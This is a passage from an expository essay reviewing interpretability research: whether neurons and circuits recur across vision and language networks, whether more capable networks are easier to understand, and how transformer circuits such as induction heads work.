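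Li and colleagues also required each neuron to have a different partner, and some of the matches became much worse. This may be because one network uses, say, six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a good match. Consistent with this, they found that small groups of neurons in different networks tended to represent the same range of things even when the individual neurons differed. *Convergent Learning* therefore provides fairly good evidence that networks share representations but only partial evidence that they share individual neurons, and it did not compare circuits.

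### Shared representations and the Platonic hypothesis

Later research on representations produced mixed results, according to the review in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). Some studies found very low similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Others joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a linear connection, and the combined network worked almost as well as the originals. If a linear connection is enough, the two networks must encode much of the same information in compatible ways. But the connection can mix the neurons freely, so its success is not evidence that individual neurons match.

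The best-known recent version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. They argued that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when some models learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that people perceive only shadows of a deeper reality. Under the hypothesis, images and text are both shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should represent that world in similar ways.

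One way researchers test the hypothesis is to give pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they check whether the two models place the same other pairs closest to it.

However, two models can agree on many neighbors just because both put dogs near dogs and boats near boats, even if they organize the different dogs in completely different ways. Some measures also give higher scores to wider layers, especially when researchers use few examples, so larger models can appear to converge because of their size alone. A fair test compares the score with one from shuffled pairs of pictures and captions, and repeats the comparison within narrow categories.

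Even perfect agreement about distances would support only the claim that networks share representations. In the example of the cat and the car, the two layers agreed completely about distances, but only one had a cat neuron. The hypothesis could therefore be entirely correct even if different networks have no common set of neurons for researchers to catalogue.

### How many neurons recur?

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and three colleagues looked for matching neurons in eight vision models, which differed from one another far more than the models Li and colleagues had compared. Five recognized or encoded images, and three generated them. Some had learned from category labels, some from text, and some from images alone.

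The researchers gave 1,600 generated images to the recognition models and compared activations at every position. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. The neurons that matched across all the models typically formed about 50 groups. For photographs of anglers holding a tench, these included groups for the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, outlines and shading.

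*Rosetta Neurons* also offers a partial answer to the objection about correlated features. Because some of the models generated images, the researchers could find out what a matched pair of neurons responded to by searching for images that activated both. One pair that might have seemed to detect hats turned out to respond to the color red. In another test, they recorded how the matched neurons in a recognition model responded to photographs of dogs, then searched for images from a cat generator that produced the same pattern in the partner neurons. The resulting images showed cats in the dogs' poses. These results are good evidence that very different models share features, but about 50 matched groups is few for networks with thousands of neurons.

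Gurnee and colleagues asked what share of neurons recur across language models. To make recurrence as likely as they could, they compared five copies of GPT2, an early OpenAI language model, that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron, they searched each of the other copies for the neuron with the most similar activations over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

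They also repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random combinations of them. This control is important because a layer contains the same information after such mixing. If the match is equally good, there is nothing special about the individual neuron. The score for neuron *i* was

excess_i = average over other models of [max_j r(i, j) − max_j r_mixed(i, j)]

where r is the correlation with neuron *j* of the other model and r_mixed is the correlation with one of the random combinations. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 and a best random match of 0.25 would score 0.55.

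The researchers called a neuron universal if its score exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admitted had no principled basis. In one copy of GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27 percent) qualified. The share was 4.16 percent in GPT2-small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, another small language model. A different threshold would change these figures, but probably no strict threshold would make universal neurons a majority.

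The neurons that did recur were usually easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, each responding to its letter and, more weakly, to words beginning with it. Other neurons responded to medical text, or to any word after a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing neurons that recur across networks significantly increased the model's errors, and that more than 80 percent of these neurons remained universal at later stages of training.

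Some larger patterns recurred much more reliably than individual neurons. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that make particular tokens more likely become increasingly common after about the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that make particular tokens less likely outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This shared layout of simple functions gives some support to the idea of shared circuits, even though most individual neurons had no close match.

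The study left open whether the share of universal neurons falls as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured this in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They compared models from different families and counted only pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of matches grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so matched neurons made up a smaller share of larger models.

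The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a 50-fold increase. At those rates, a catalogue of the shared neurons would grow 7 to 15 times from the smallest model to the largest, but the share of the network it covers would fall to between a seventh and a third of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so having more neurons to choose from does not by itself explain the result.

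Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by superposition. In their account, the most useful features have neurons of their own, and these neurons recur because the same features are useful in every network. Less useful features share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. If the usefulness of the feature ranked *r* is proportional to r^−β, their model predicts that the number of recurring neurons grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons in the network. The measured rates would then correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

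The same trend could occur without superposition. Larger networks may divide broad concepts into narrower ones, as Cammarata's did with cars. If different networks divide them differently, fewer of their neurons will match, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. The falling share is therefore evidence against a complete catalogue of neurons, but it does not show why neurons fail to match.

A feature spread over several neurons could recur in another network as a direction in activation space, and comparing single neurons would miss it. Olah raised this possibility in *Interpretability Dreams*. He thought universality would probably prove true "to at least some extent", but said superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models. Researchers can look for shared directions by training a sparse autoencoder on each model and matching the features. But the features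 depend partly on the autoencoder's settings, as Gorton's double-curve neuron showed, so a failed match may come from a difference between the autoencoders rather than the models. Researchers should therefore first compare several autoencoders trained on the same model. If only half of the features recur there, they can't expect much more than half to recur between two different models.

### One task, one method and different circuits

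Vision and language models are too complicated for anyone to list all their circuits and compare them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) therefore used tasks simple enough to work out in full. One was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The others used other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects.

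For clock addition, a network can turn each number into an angle. With *n* hours and a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2πka/n. The network adds the angles of *a* and *b* and gives each possible answer *c* the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

where the sum runs over the frequencies the network uses. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, whichever frequencies those are. The table shows the calculation for 3 + 4 on a clock with five hours, where the answer is 2.

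| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

A network that uses k = 1 and one that uses k = 2 get the right answer by the same method. But their neurons respond to different inputs, so someone comparing their activations would find few matches.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks of different designs consistently learned the general method, but used different frequencies or, for other mathematical groups, different counterparts of frequencies. How many they learned, and in what order, also varied with the random starting weights. The researchers called this good evidence for "weak universality", in which networks follow the same principles, and against "strong universality", in which they contain the same features and circuits.

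The result is more convincing than most because the researchers understood the networks well. In the network that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, two components that the method predicts explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the output. Keeping only these two components reduced the error on new examples by 70 percent.

The task may exaggerate how arbitrary circuits are, though, because every frequency works equally well on a clock with 113 hours. Networks trained on photographs have less freedom in which features they learn, because edges and curves are more common there than most other patterns. That may be why early vision features recur so often, but it gives little reason to expect rarer features in later layers to recur too.

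How much variation researchers find also depends on how abstractly they describe a circuit. Researchers had described two apparently different ways for networks to do clock addition, known as the "clock" and the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. On a clock with 59 hours, for example, a group with a frequency of 15 leaves candidates about four hours apart. The correct answer is the candidate common to all the groups. After a suitable renumbering of the inputs, neurons from a pizza network look almost the same as simpler ones.

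This supports shared circuits at the level of the algorithm but not at the level of neurons and weights. The abstract description still saves work, because researchers who know it can look for the frequencies in a new network. But a description can be too abstract to be useful. Saying only that two networks both add correctly, for example, does not identify a shared circuit.

### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse brain

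The circuits researchers also hoped that universality might extend to brains. Olah compared some of CLIP's neurons with the "Halle Berry" neurons that neuroscientists had found in people, which respond to both a person's picture and their name. Biologists had also found curve detectors in animals before anyone found them in InceptionV1. These parallels are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the researchers already knew what biologists had found.

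Olah and colleagues therefore suggested a harder test in 2020. They thought it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if biologists found a feature in a brain that had first been discovered in an artificial network. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported neurons with a similar preference. The team was studying how much a picture could change and still excite the same neuron in the part of the mouse brain that first processes vision, and had not set out to find these detectors.

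The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons, and trained artificial networks to predict the responses. They used these networks to design 20 images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice. In a test of 500 neurons, the images produced on average 75 percent of the response to each neuron's single best image, not far below the 85 percent they had aimed for.

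For many neurons, one part of the images kept a fixed pattern, while the other could show any piece of a particular texture. In 77 percent of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, the changeable part contained finer detail than the fixed part, and in 5 percent it contained coarser detail. The researchers also filled the objects and backgrounds of bird photographs with stripes. According to the models, 99 percent of the neurons preferred a picture with a boundary in it, most often one where the width of the stripes changed.

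Ding and colleagues wrote that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be a common way for artificial and biological systems to find boundaries. The features are similar but not identical. InceptionV1's detectors respond to smooth areas in general, while the mouse neurons respond best to a particular pattern on the coarser side. Ding and colleagues also ran the test with stripes only on the models, which were convolutional networks and might favor features that such networks learn easily. The discovery was not entirely independent of the prediction either, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, a coauthor of the study, for discussing links with neuroscience in 2020.

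The mouse study therefore moderately supports the idea that brains and artificial networks share features, and it comes closer than any earlier parallel to the test that the circuits researchers proposed. It does not yet support the idea that they share circuits. Ding and colleagues examined connections in a detailed map of one mouse's brain, using 19 neurons with 706 connected pairs, and found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the picture than the neurons that sent them input. But they did not check whether the boundary neurons combine separate inputs for fine detail and smooth areas, as the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNetV2-50 do.

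## Do more capable networks become easier to understand?

Olah expected, roughly, that each new network would be easier to understand than the last, which would make differences between networks matter less. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger described a graph Olah liked to use, which plotted how well people could understand a model against its capability.

### The curve of 2019

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression that predicts house prices, for example, multiplies each fact about a house by a number and adds up the results, so it is easy to see what raises the price. The curve then falls as models become messier, and rises again as they improve, up to about human-level ability. Beyond that it falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become alien to people.

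Olah attributed the messy stretch to limited capacity. In Hubinger's account, a weak network lacks the capacity to represent the concepts it needs, so it relies on confused approximations of them. A network that could not represent a dog's head, for instance, might use a mixture of brown fur and dark spots instead. A stronger network can represent the proper concept, which a person is more likely to recognize.

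The one comparison the post gave as evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. This fits the idea that more accurate networks are clearer, but it is harder to explain by capacity, because InceptionV1 has far fewer parameters. It is much deeper, so it may have more capacity in some other sense. But the two networks also differ in design, and Olah's group had developed its tools mostly on InceptionV1, so this one comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

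In the comments, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, belonged on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate without examining it, but he thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He said the same was true of ordinary vision models, from which he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He expected alien concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who absorbed them, but increasingly hard to absorb. Hubinger thought the curve might not fall a second time if people had help from AI systems.

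Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post on the same forum, found the evidence for the curve weak. Image classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but Filan thought nobody could be confident of this without knowing how the networks built those concepts. Filan also argued that even simple concepts might be hard to find, since people understand one another's concepts easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain.

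### A game-playing agent and the diversity hypothesis

In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* applied the group's methods to an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. The agent was a small convolutional network that saw one 64×64 image at a time.

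The researchers found readable features mainly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which detected coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. The game varied the positions of these objects from level to level, but its visual patterns and rules hardly varied, and the layers that seemed to deal with them were hard to read. This led the researchers to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. Without that variety, a network can do well by memorizing and does not need to learn general features, which were the only kind the researchers expected people to understand.

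To test this, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two for each set size. Two researchers then scored eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the agent's estimate of success made sense. The table shows averages of the published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
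|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

Size can't explain the difference, and neither can success in training, since all the agents completed more than 99 percent of the levels they had trained on. The agents with readable features were the ones that did well on new levels. This is a version of Olah's curve, but with varied data as the cause instead of capacity. The relation was not smooth, though, because agents trained on 1,000 levels did better on new ones than agents trained on 100, but their features were no easier to read.

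The ratings were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53 percent of the features as readable and the other rated 9 percent as readable. The raters did not know how many levels each agent had seen, but they could sometimes guess, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. The researchers called their hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, these flaws do not easily explain a rise from under 20 percent to over 80 percent.

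The researchers also tested a feature they had labeled as detecting buzzsaws by editing the weights to blind the agent to them. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other kinds of failure barely changed, so the label was correct. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the figure rose to 32.2 percent, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Even a clear feature may account for only part of how a network responds to an object.

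### Neurons in CLIP that respond to words and pictures

CLIP learned from pictures and captions collected from the internet, which are much more varied than ImageNet. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision network. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76 percent interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic with meanings they could identify. They could not explain the other 6 percent. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent. Even 64 percent is far above the share that people could interpret in InceptionV1's last layer at the time, which was about 5 percent.

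Many of CLIP's neurons were also more abstract. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", whereas a face detector in InceptionV1 barely responded to drawings or text. A neuron for Donald Trump also fired, though more weakly, for close associates such as Mike Pence. More than 90 percent of the pictures that made it fire very strongly were related to Trump, so the label described its strongest responses much better than its weaker ones.

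Other findings fit the curve less well. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the team found no neuron for the city and no obvious way that neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city" combined to represent it. One polysemantic neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, possibly because the words are spelled similarly. The team also struggled to make feature visualization, its main tool, work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

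The neurons that respond to both words and pictures also helped explain why text in a photograph can make the network misclassify it. One neuron fires for piggy banks and other things related to money, and also for the text "$$$". Dollar signs written on a photograph of a dog therefore activate this neuron much as a piggy bank would, and its output counts as evidence for "piggy bank". To measure this effect, Goh and colleagues pasted a short text onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, eight times on each.

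| Text on the photograph | Label it was meant to produce | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

They found three of these texts by looking for neurons sensitive to writing, and the fourth by trying category names. The neurons' labels therefore led to correct predictions about the whole network, though Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read. The test also made CLIP choose one label for a picture that contained both an object and a word, so a wrong answer does not mean it failed to detect the object. But the errors do show that a recognizable concept can affect a network's answers in ways a person would not expect.

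### How far feature visualizations can be trusted

How easy a network seems to understand depends on the tools as well as the network. For the CoinRun agent, feature visualization produced only clouds of color beyond the first layer, and nothing the researchers tried improved them. Anyone relying on that method alone would have concluded that the agent had no readable features, but the researchers found detectors for coins and walls by using frames from the game. They suspected that feature visualization failed because the agent relied on small patterns of pixels, which worked in the game but behaved unpredictably on the unnatural images that the method produces while optimizing an image.

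Feature visualization can also produce a clear picture of the wrong thing. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built a small circuit that makes feature visualization misrepresent what a neuron detects. They started with a unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 that detected feathers, and added a classifier that distinguished photographs from the artificial images that feature visualization produces. The circuit passed on the feather unit's response to photographs, but for artificial images it passed on the response of a different unit, such as one for donuts. Feature visualization therefore produced a donut for a unit that detected feathers in photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

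Ordinary training is unlikely to build such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated a picture for each output category and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. Their score for a layer amounts to

score = (r_picture − r_other) / (r_same − r_other)

Here r_picture is the average correlation between the activations for a category's generated picture and those for photographs of that category. r_same compares photographs from the same category, and r_other compares photographs from different categories. A score of 1 means the network processes the generated picture of a cat as it does a photograph of one. A score of 0 means the activations for the generated picture are no closer to those for cat photographs than the activations for pizza photographs are.

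The scores stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They recommended using it to suggest ideas but not to confirm them.

That conclusion is somewhat broader than the test, which covered output categories but not neurons in the middle of the network. The result matters most for late-layer neurons that researchers labeled mainly from a picture.

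Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images that excite and inhibit a unit most are not enough to predict its response to other images, unless the unit computes an extremely simple function. For example, the same picture of a dog could excite two units most, even if one responded to all dogs and the other only to that picture. The proof does not establish how often such predictions fail for trained neurons.

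### Testing whether people can predict a neuron

A fairer comparison needs the same test for every network and judges who did not build the tools. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited more than 1,900 people online to study 767 units from nine networks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

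The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. Some networks were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures from the internet. One was trained to resist adversarial examples.

When the example images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent but was unrelated to how often people chose correctly. When the examples were feature visualizations, people did worse on every network tested this way, and their scores tended to fall as the networks' ImageNet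 accuracy rose. Training networks against adversarial examples made their visualizations considerably more helpful, but photographs still helped more.

A score of 80 percent also overstates how clear the neurons were, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell almost to chance. People could recognize what activated a neuron most strongly but had a poor idea of how it usually behaved.

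The test had a flaw that affects comparisons between networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, probably by working out what the unit did *not* respond to. The original scores were 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer, so the transformer was further above its baseline and, by that measure, the clearer of the two. The original study therefore gives good reason to doubt that scale brings large improvements, but it cannot show which of two similar networks is clearer.

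Cost was another limitation. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024 Zimmermann and Brendel, with David Klindt, replaced the human judges with a computer measure of how similar images look. According to Colin and colleagues, the results agreed with human judgments, and most of the difference between models came from a minority of extremely unclear units. Two networks could therefore have equally clear typical units while one had many more units that nobody could explain, and an auditor would care more about those than about the average.

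### Size, accuracy, design and training

Colin and colleagues avoided the problems of guessing by elimination and polysemantic neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layers of six vision transformers and showed people what activated each feature. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how well independent descriptions agreed. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

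| Model | What it learned from | Clicks (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labeled images | 80.3 | 0.49 |
| ViT-B | labeled images | 86.0 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.43 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.44 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.44 |

The last four are foundation models, trained for general use, and are more accurate on ImageNet than the two older networks. All four were harder to interpret than ViT-B, which is about the same size. The comparison may favor ViT-B somewhat, because the researchers chose the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, and a model trained on labels is likely to have features that match such categories.

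Size alone has at most a small effect on how easy a network is to understand. In the table, ViT-S and ViT-B come closest to a fair comparison, and the larger ViT-B was slightly clearer on both measures. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful difference between ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. Cammarata's improved networks were broadly readable at every size he tried. These results offer little support for the claim that networks are confusing because their capacity is limited, though they also don't suggest that larger networks are reliably harder to understand.

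Higher accuracy does not seem to help much either. In Colin and colleagues' results, more accurate models tended to be slightly less clear, though six models are too few to establish a trend. The best evidence on the other side comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), where smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower on automatic measures of clarity, as Olah's curve would predict. But size and accuracy vary together in that comparison, and the scores depend on image similarity as measured by another model.

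The evidence about network design is contradictory. The same automatic measures usually rated vision transformers as less clear than the better convolutional networks, but a transformer ranked above ResNet-50 in the corrected human scores. ConvNeXt-B did worse than GoogLeNet in the 2023 test, yet Cammarata could interpret nearly every last-layer neuron in a network that was reportedly also a ConvNeXt. Cammarata had newer tools and much more time than the online participants. The 2023 test also sampled the outputs of residual blocks, where features may overlap more than in the neurons.

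Training has a more evident effect, but more data did not always make networks easier to understand. In the 2023 study, networks trained on 400 million images were no clearer overall than networks of similar design trained on ImageNet. But their later layers were clearer than their early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the ImageNet networks. This may be why CLIP's neurons looked so clear in 2021, when Goh and colleagues examined only the last convolutional layer.

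A model's training objective could matter as much as the amount of data. DINOv3, whose training encourages features that respond to small areas of an image, was much easier to understand than DINOv2. Across all six models, people understood features better when the features' responses were more concentrated (a rank correlation of 0.91 for the clicking task). Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relation among single neurons and found none, so it may hold only for sparse autoencoder features or for differences between whole models. If it does hold, training networks to have localized features would be a more promising way to make them understandable than waiting for larger ones.

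The rising part of the curve has mostly not held up as a general rule. The CoinRun experiment supports a narrower claim, that networks which learn to generalize from varied data are easier to understand than networks which memorize. That does not imply that networks keep getting easier to understand as they become still more capable.

The falling part of the curve is harder to judge. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that people struggle to understand, which sounds like Olah's alien concepts. But these models may be unclear simply because their features respond to large, diffuse areas. Researchers also had not agreed on a scale for ability, so a supporter of the curve could explain almost any decline by saying that the model had passed the peak.

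Olah expected people to grasp alien concepts with enough effort, which suggests a way to tell alien features from confused ones. Participants in these studies spent minutes on features they had never seen, while the circuits researchers spent months on ten neurons. Researchers could give judges hours with each feature and measure how much their predictions improve. Large gains would suggest that the features are alien but learnable, while almost no improvement would suggest that they are confused. Judges' confidence would be a poor substitute for this test, since participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately.

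## How far did circuit analysis get in language models?

In late 2021, a few months after *Distill* went on its break, Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic started a successor to the Circuits thread. The forum post *Transformer Circuits* quotes the question they set themselves: "Can we reverse engineer transformer language models into human-understandable computer programs?" In their first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published that December, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that the circuits approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for language models. They began with models far too small to be of practical use.

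### From pixels to tokens

A language model receives text as a row of tokens and estimates which token comes next. It first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix W_E, and gets a list of numbers. This list is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. At the end, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which typically has about 50,000 entries.

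Most transformers alternate two kinds of layer. An MLP layer works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W_out · g(W_in · x)

Here x is the stream at one position and g is a nonlinear function much like a ReLU. The hidden units, g(W_in · x), are the MLP neurons, and there are usually four times as many of them as there are numbers in x.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each one has several heads, which work independently and add their outputs to the stream. For one head, the output at position *i* is

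output_i = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

where the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The attention pattern A_ij sets how much position *i* takes from position *j*, and it depends on the text:

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j)

In InceptionV1, the weight between two neurons depended on a fixed offset, such as two squares to the left. An attention head can instead take information from the previous verb, however far back it is. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a layer whose heads always attended to fixed offsets would be a convolution, so people who had studied vision models could build on what they knew.

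They did lose some of their tools, though. The residual stream has no natural units to label, because an engineer could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it, which would change the numbers throughout but not the model's behavior. Feature visualization has no simple equivalent for text, because it works by making small changes to pixels, which isn't possible with words. Researchers had to rely on example texts and edit them by hand, and two of the paper's authors built an internal website for this.

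### Reading weights without an approximation

The Anthropic researchers simplified the problem drastically by removing the MLP layers. This left models with only attention heads, in one or two layers.

They kept the main technique of the vision work, which was to multiply successive sets of weights together until the result connected things a person could recognize. In InceptionV1, this meant ignoring a ReLU, so the answer could be wrong. Attention-only models have no such function between the input and the output. If researchers run the model once, save the attention patterns, and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, apart from a rescaling step that the authors set aside. For a one-layer model, the logits at position *i* are

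logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

where t_j marks which token is at position *j* and the sum over *h* covers the heads. The first term predicts the next token from the current one alone, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the other terms gives the effect of one head attending to one earlier token. The attention scores expand in the same way, into a table of how strongly each token attends to every other.

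A head in a one-layer model therefore has two tables, one for where it attends and one for what it predicts. Together they describe patterns that the researchers called skip-trigrams. For example, a head may make "mind" more likely after an earlier "keep" and a current "in". The tables also revealed a kind of error that would be puzzling to someone who saw only the model's outputs. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it predicts depends only on the earlier token, "keep". The researchers found many such errors but did not measure how much they harmed the model's performance.

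Whether this amounts to understanding the model depends on the standard. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared this to looking at a large database, where nothing about the mechanism is mysterious but there is far too much to keep in mind. They could summarize some of it, such as the fact that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied earlier tokens.

The tables were also harder to interpret than the mathematics suggests. When Anthropic researchers tried to reproduce them, the results were unexpectedly sensitive to details of training (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). In the best runs, about 25 to 75 percent of the skip-trigrams made sense. The researchers advised being suspicious of any table in which less than about 10 percent did, since a reader might be finding meaning in noise.

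### An induction head at work

With two layers, one head can use another's output. In the models studied, this mainly produced induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, the meaning of the text "lamp frog nine lamp frog" doesn't help predict the next word, but a two-layer model will predict "nine" from the repetition, as a person who noticed it would.

The circuit needs two heads. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the stream. Position 3 then stores both its own token, "nine", and the previous one, "frog". At position 5, the induction head in the second layer compares the current token, "frog", with these stored previous tokens. The table uses invented numbers, with a score of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise.

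| Position | Token | Stored previous token | Score for "frog" | Attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | frog | lamp | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | nine | frog | 4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | lamp | nine | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | frog | lamp | 0 | 0.02 |

The head then copies the tokens it attends to by raising their logits. If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, "nine" gains about 4.7, while "lamp" and "frog" gain less than 0.2 each. The shift by one position is crucial because without it, the head at position 5 would attend to the earlier "frog" and predict "frog" again.

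If the explanation is right, the matrix that sets a head's attention should match tokens with themselves, and the matrix that sets its output should copy them. Elhage and colleagues measured both tendencies for every head, and all the induction heads scored extremely high on both. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, which would have been very rare in its training data, and the heads still attended to the right places. This is the same sort of evidence as the drawn curves the team had used on InceptionV1, and it is just as persuasive.

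The real circuit was somewhat more complicated than this account. Olah later reported that a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also took input from a head that attended to several recent tokens, not just the previous one.

The paper reported that large language models form many induction heads, with the same core connection to a previous-token head as in toy models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah noted that the formation of these heads causes a visible bump in the curve that tracks a model's errors during training. None of the vision circuits had been linked to a change in a whole network's training. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a bigger circuit, made up of 26 of the 144 heads in GPT2-small, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Olah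 cautioned that they had analyzed it only on that narrow kind of text.

### The parameters that attention leaves out

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* reported "much less success" with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of the work. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters: if the residual stream has *d* numbers, the attention heads in one layer typically have about 4d² weights between them, and the MLP layer has 8d². The attention heads could not be fully analyzed either, because many of them take input from MLP layers.

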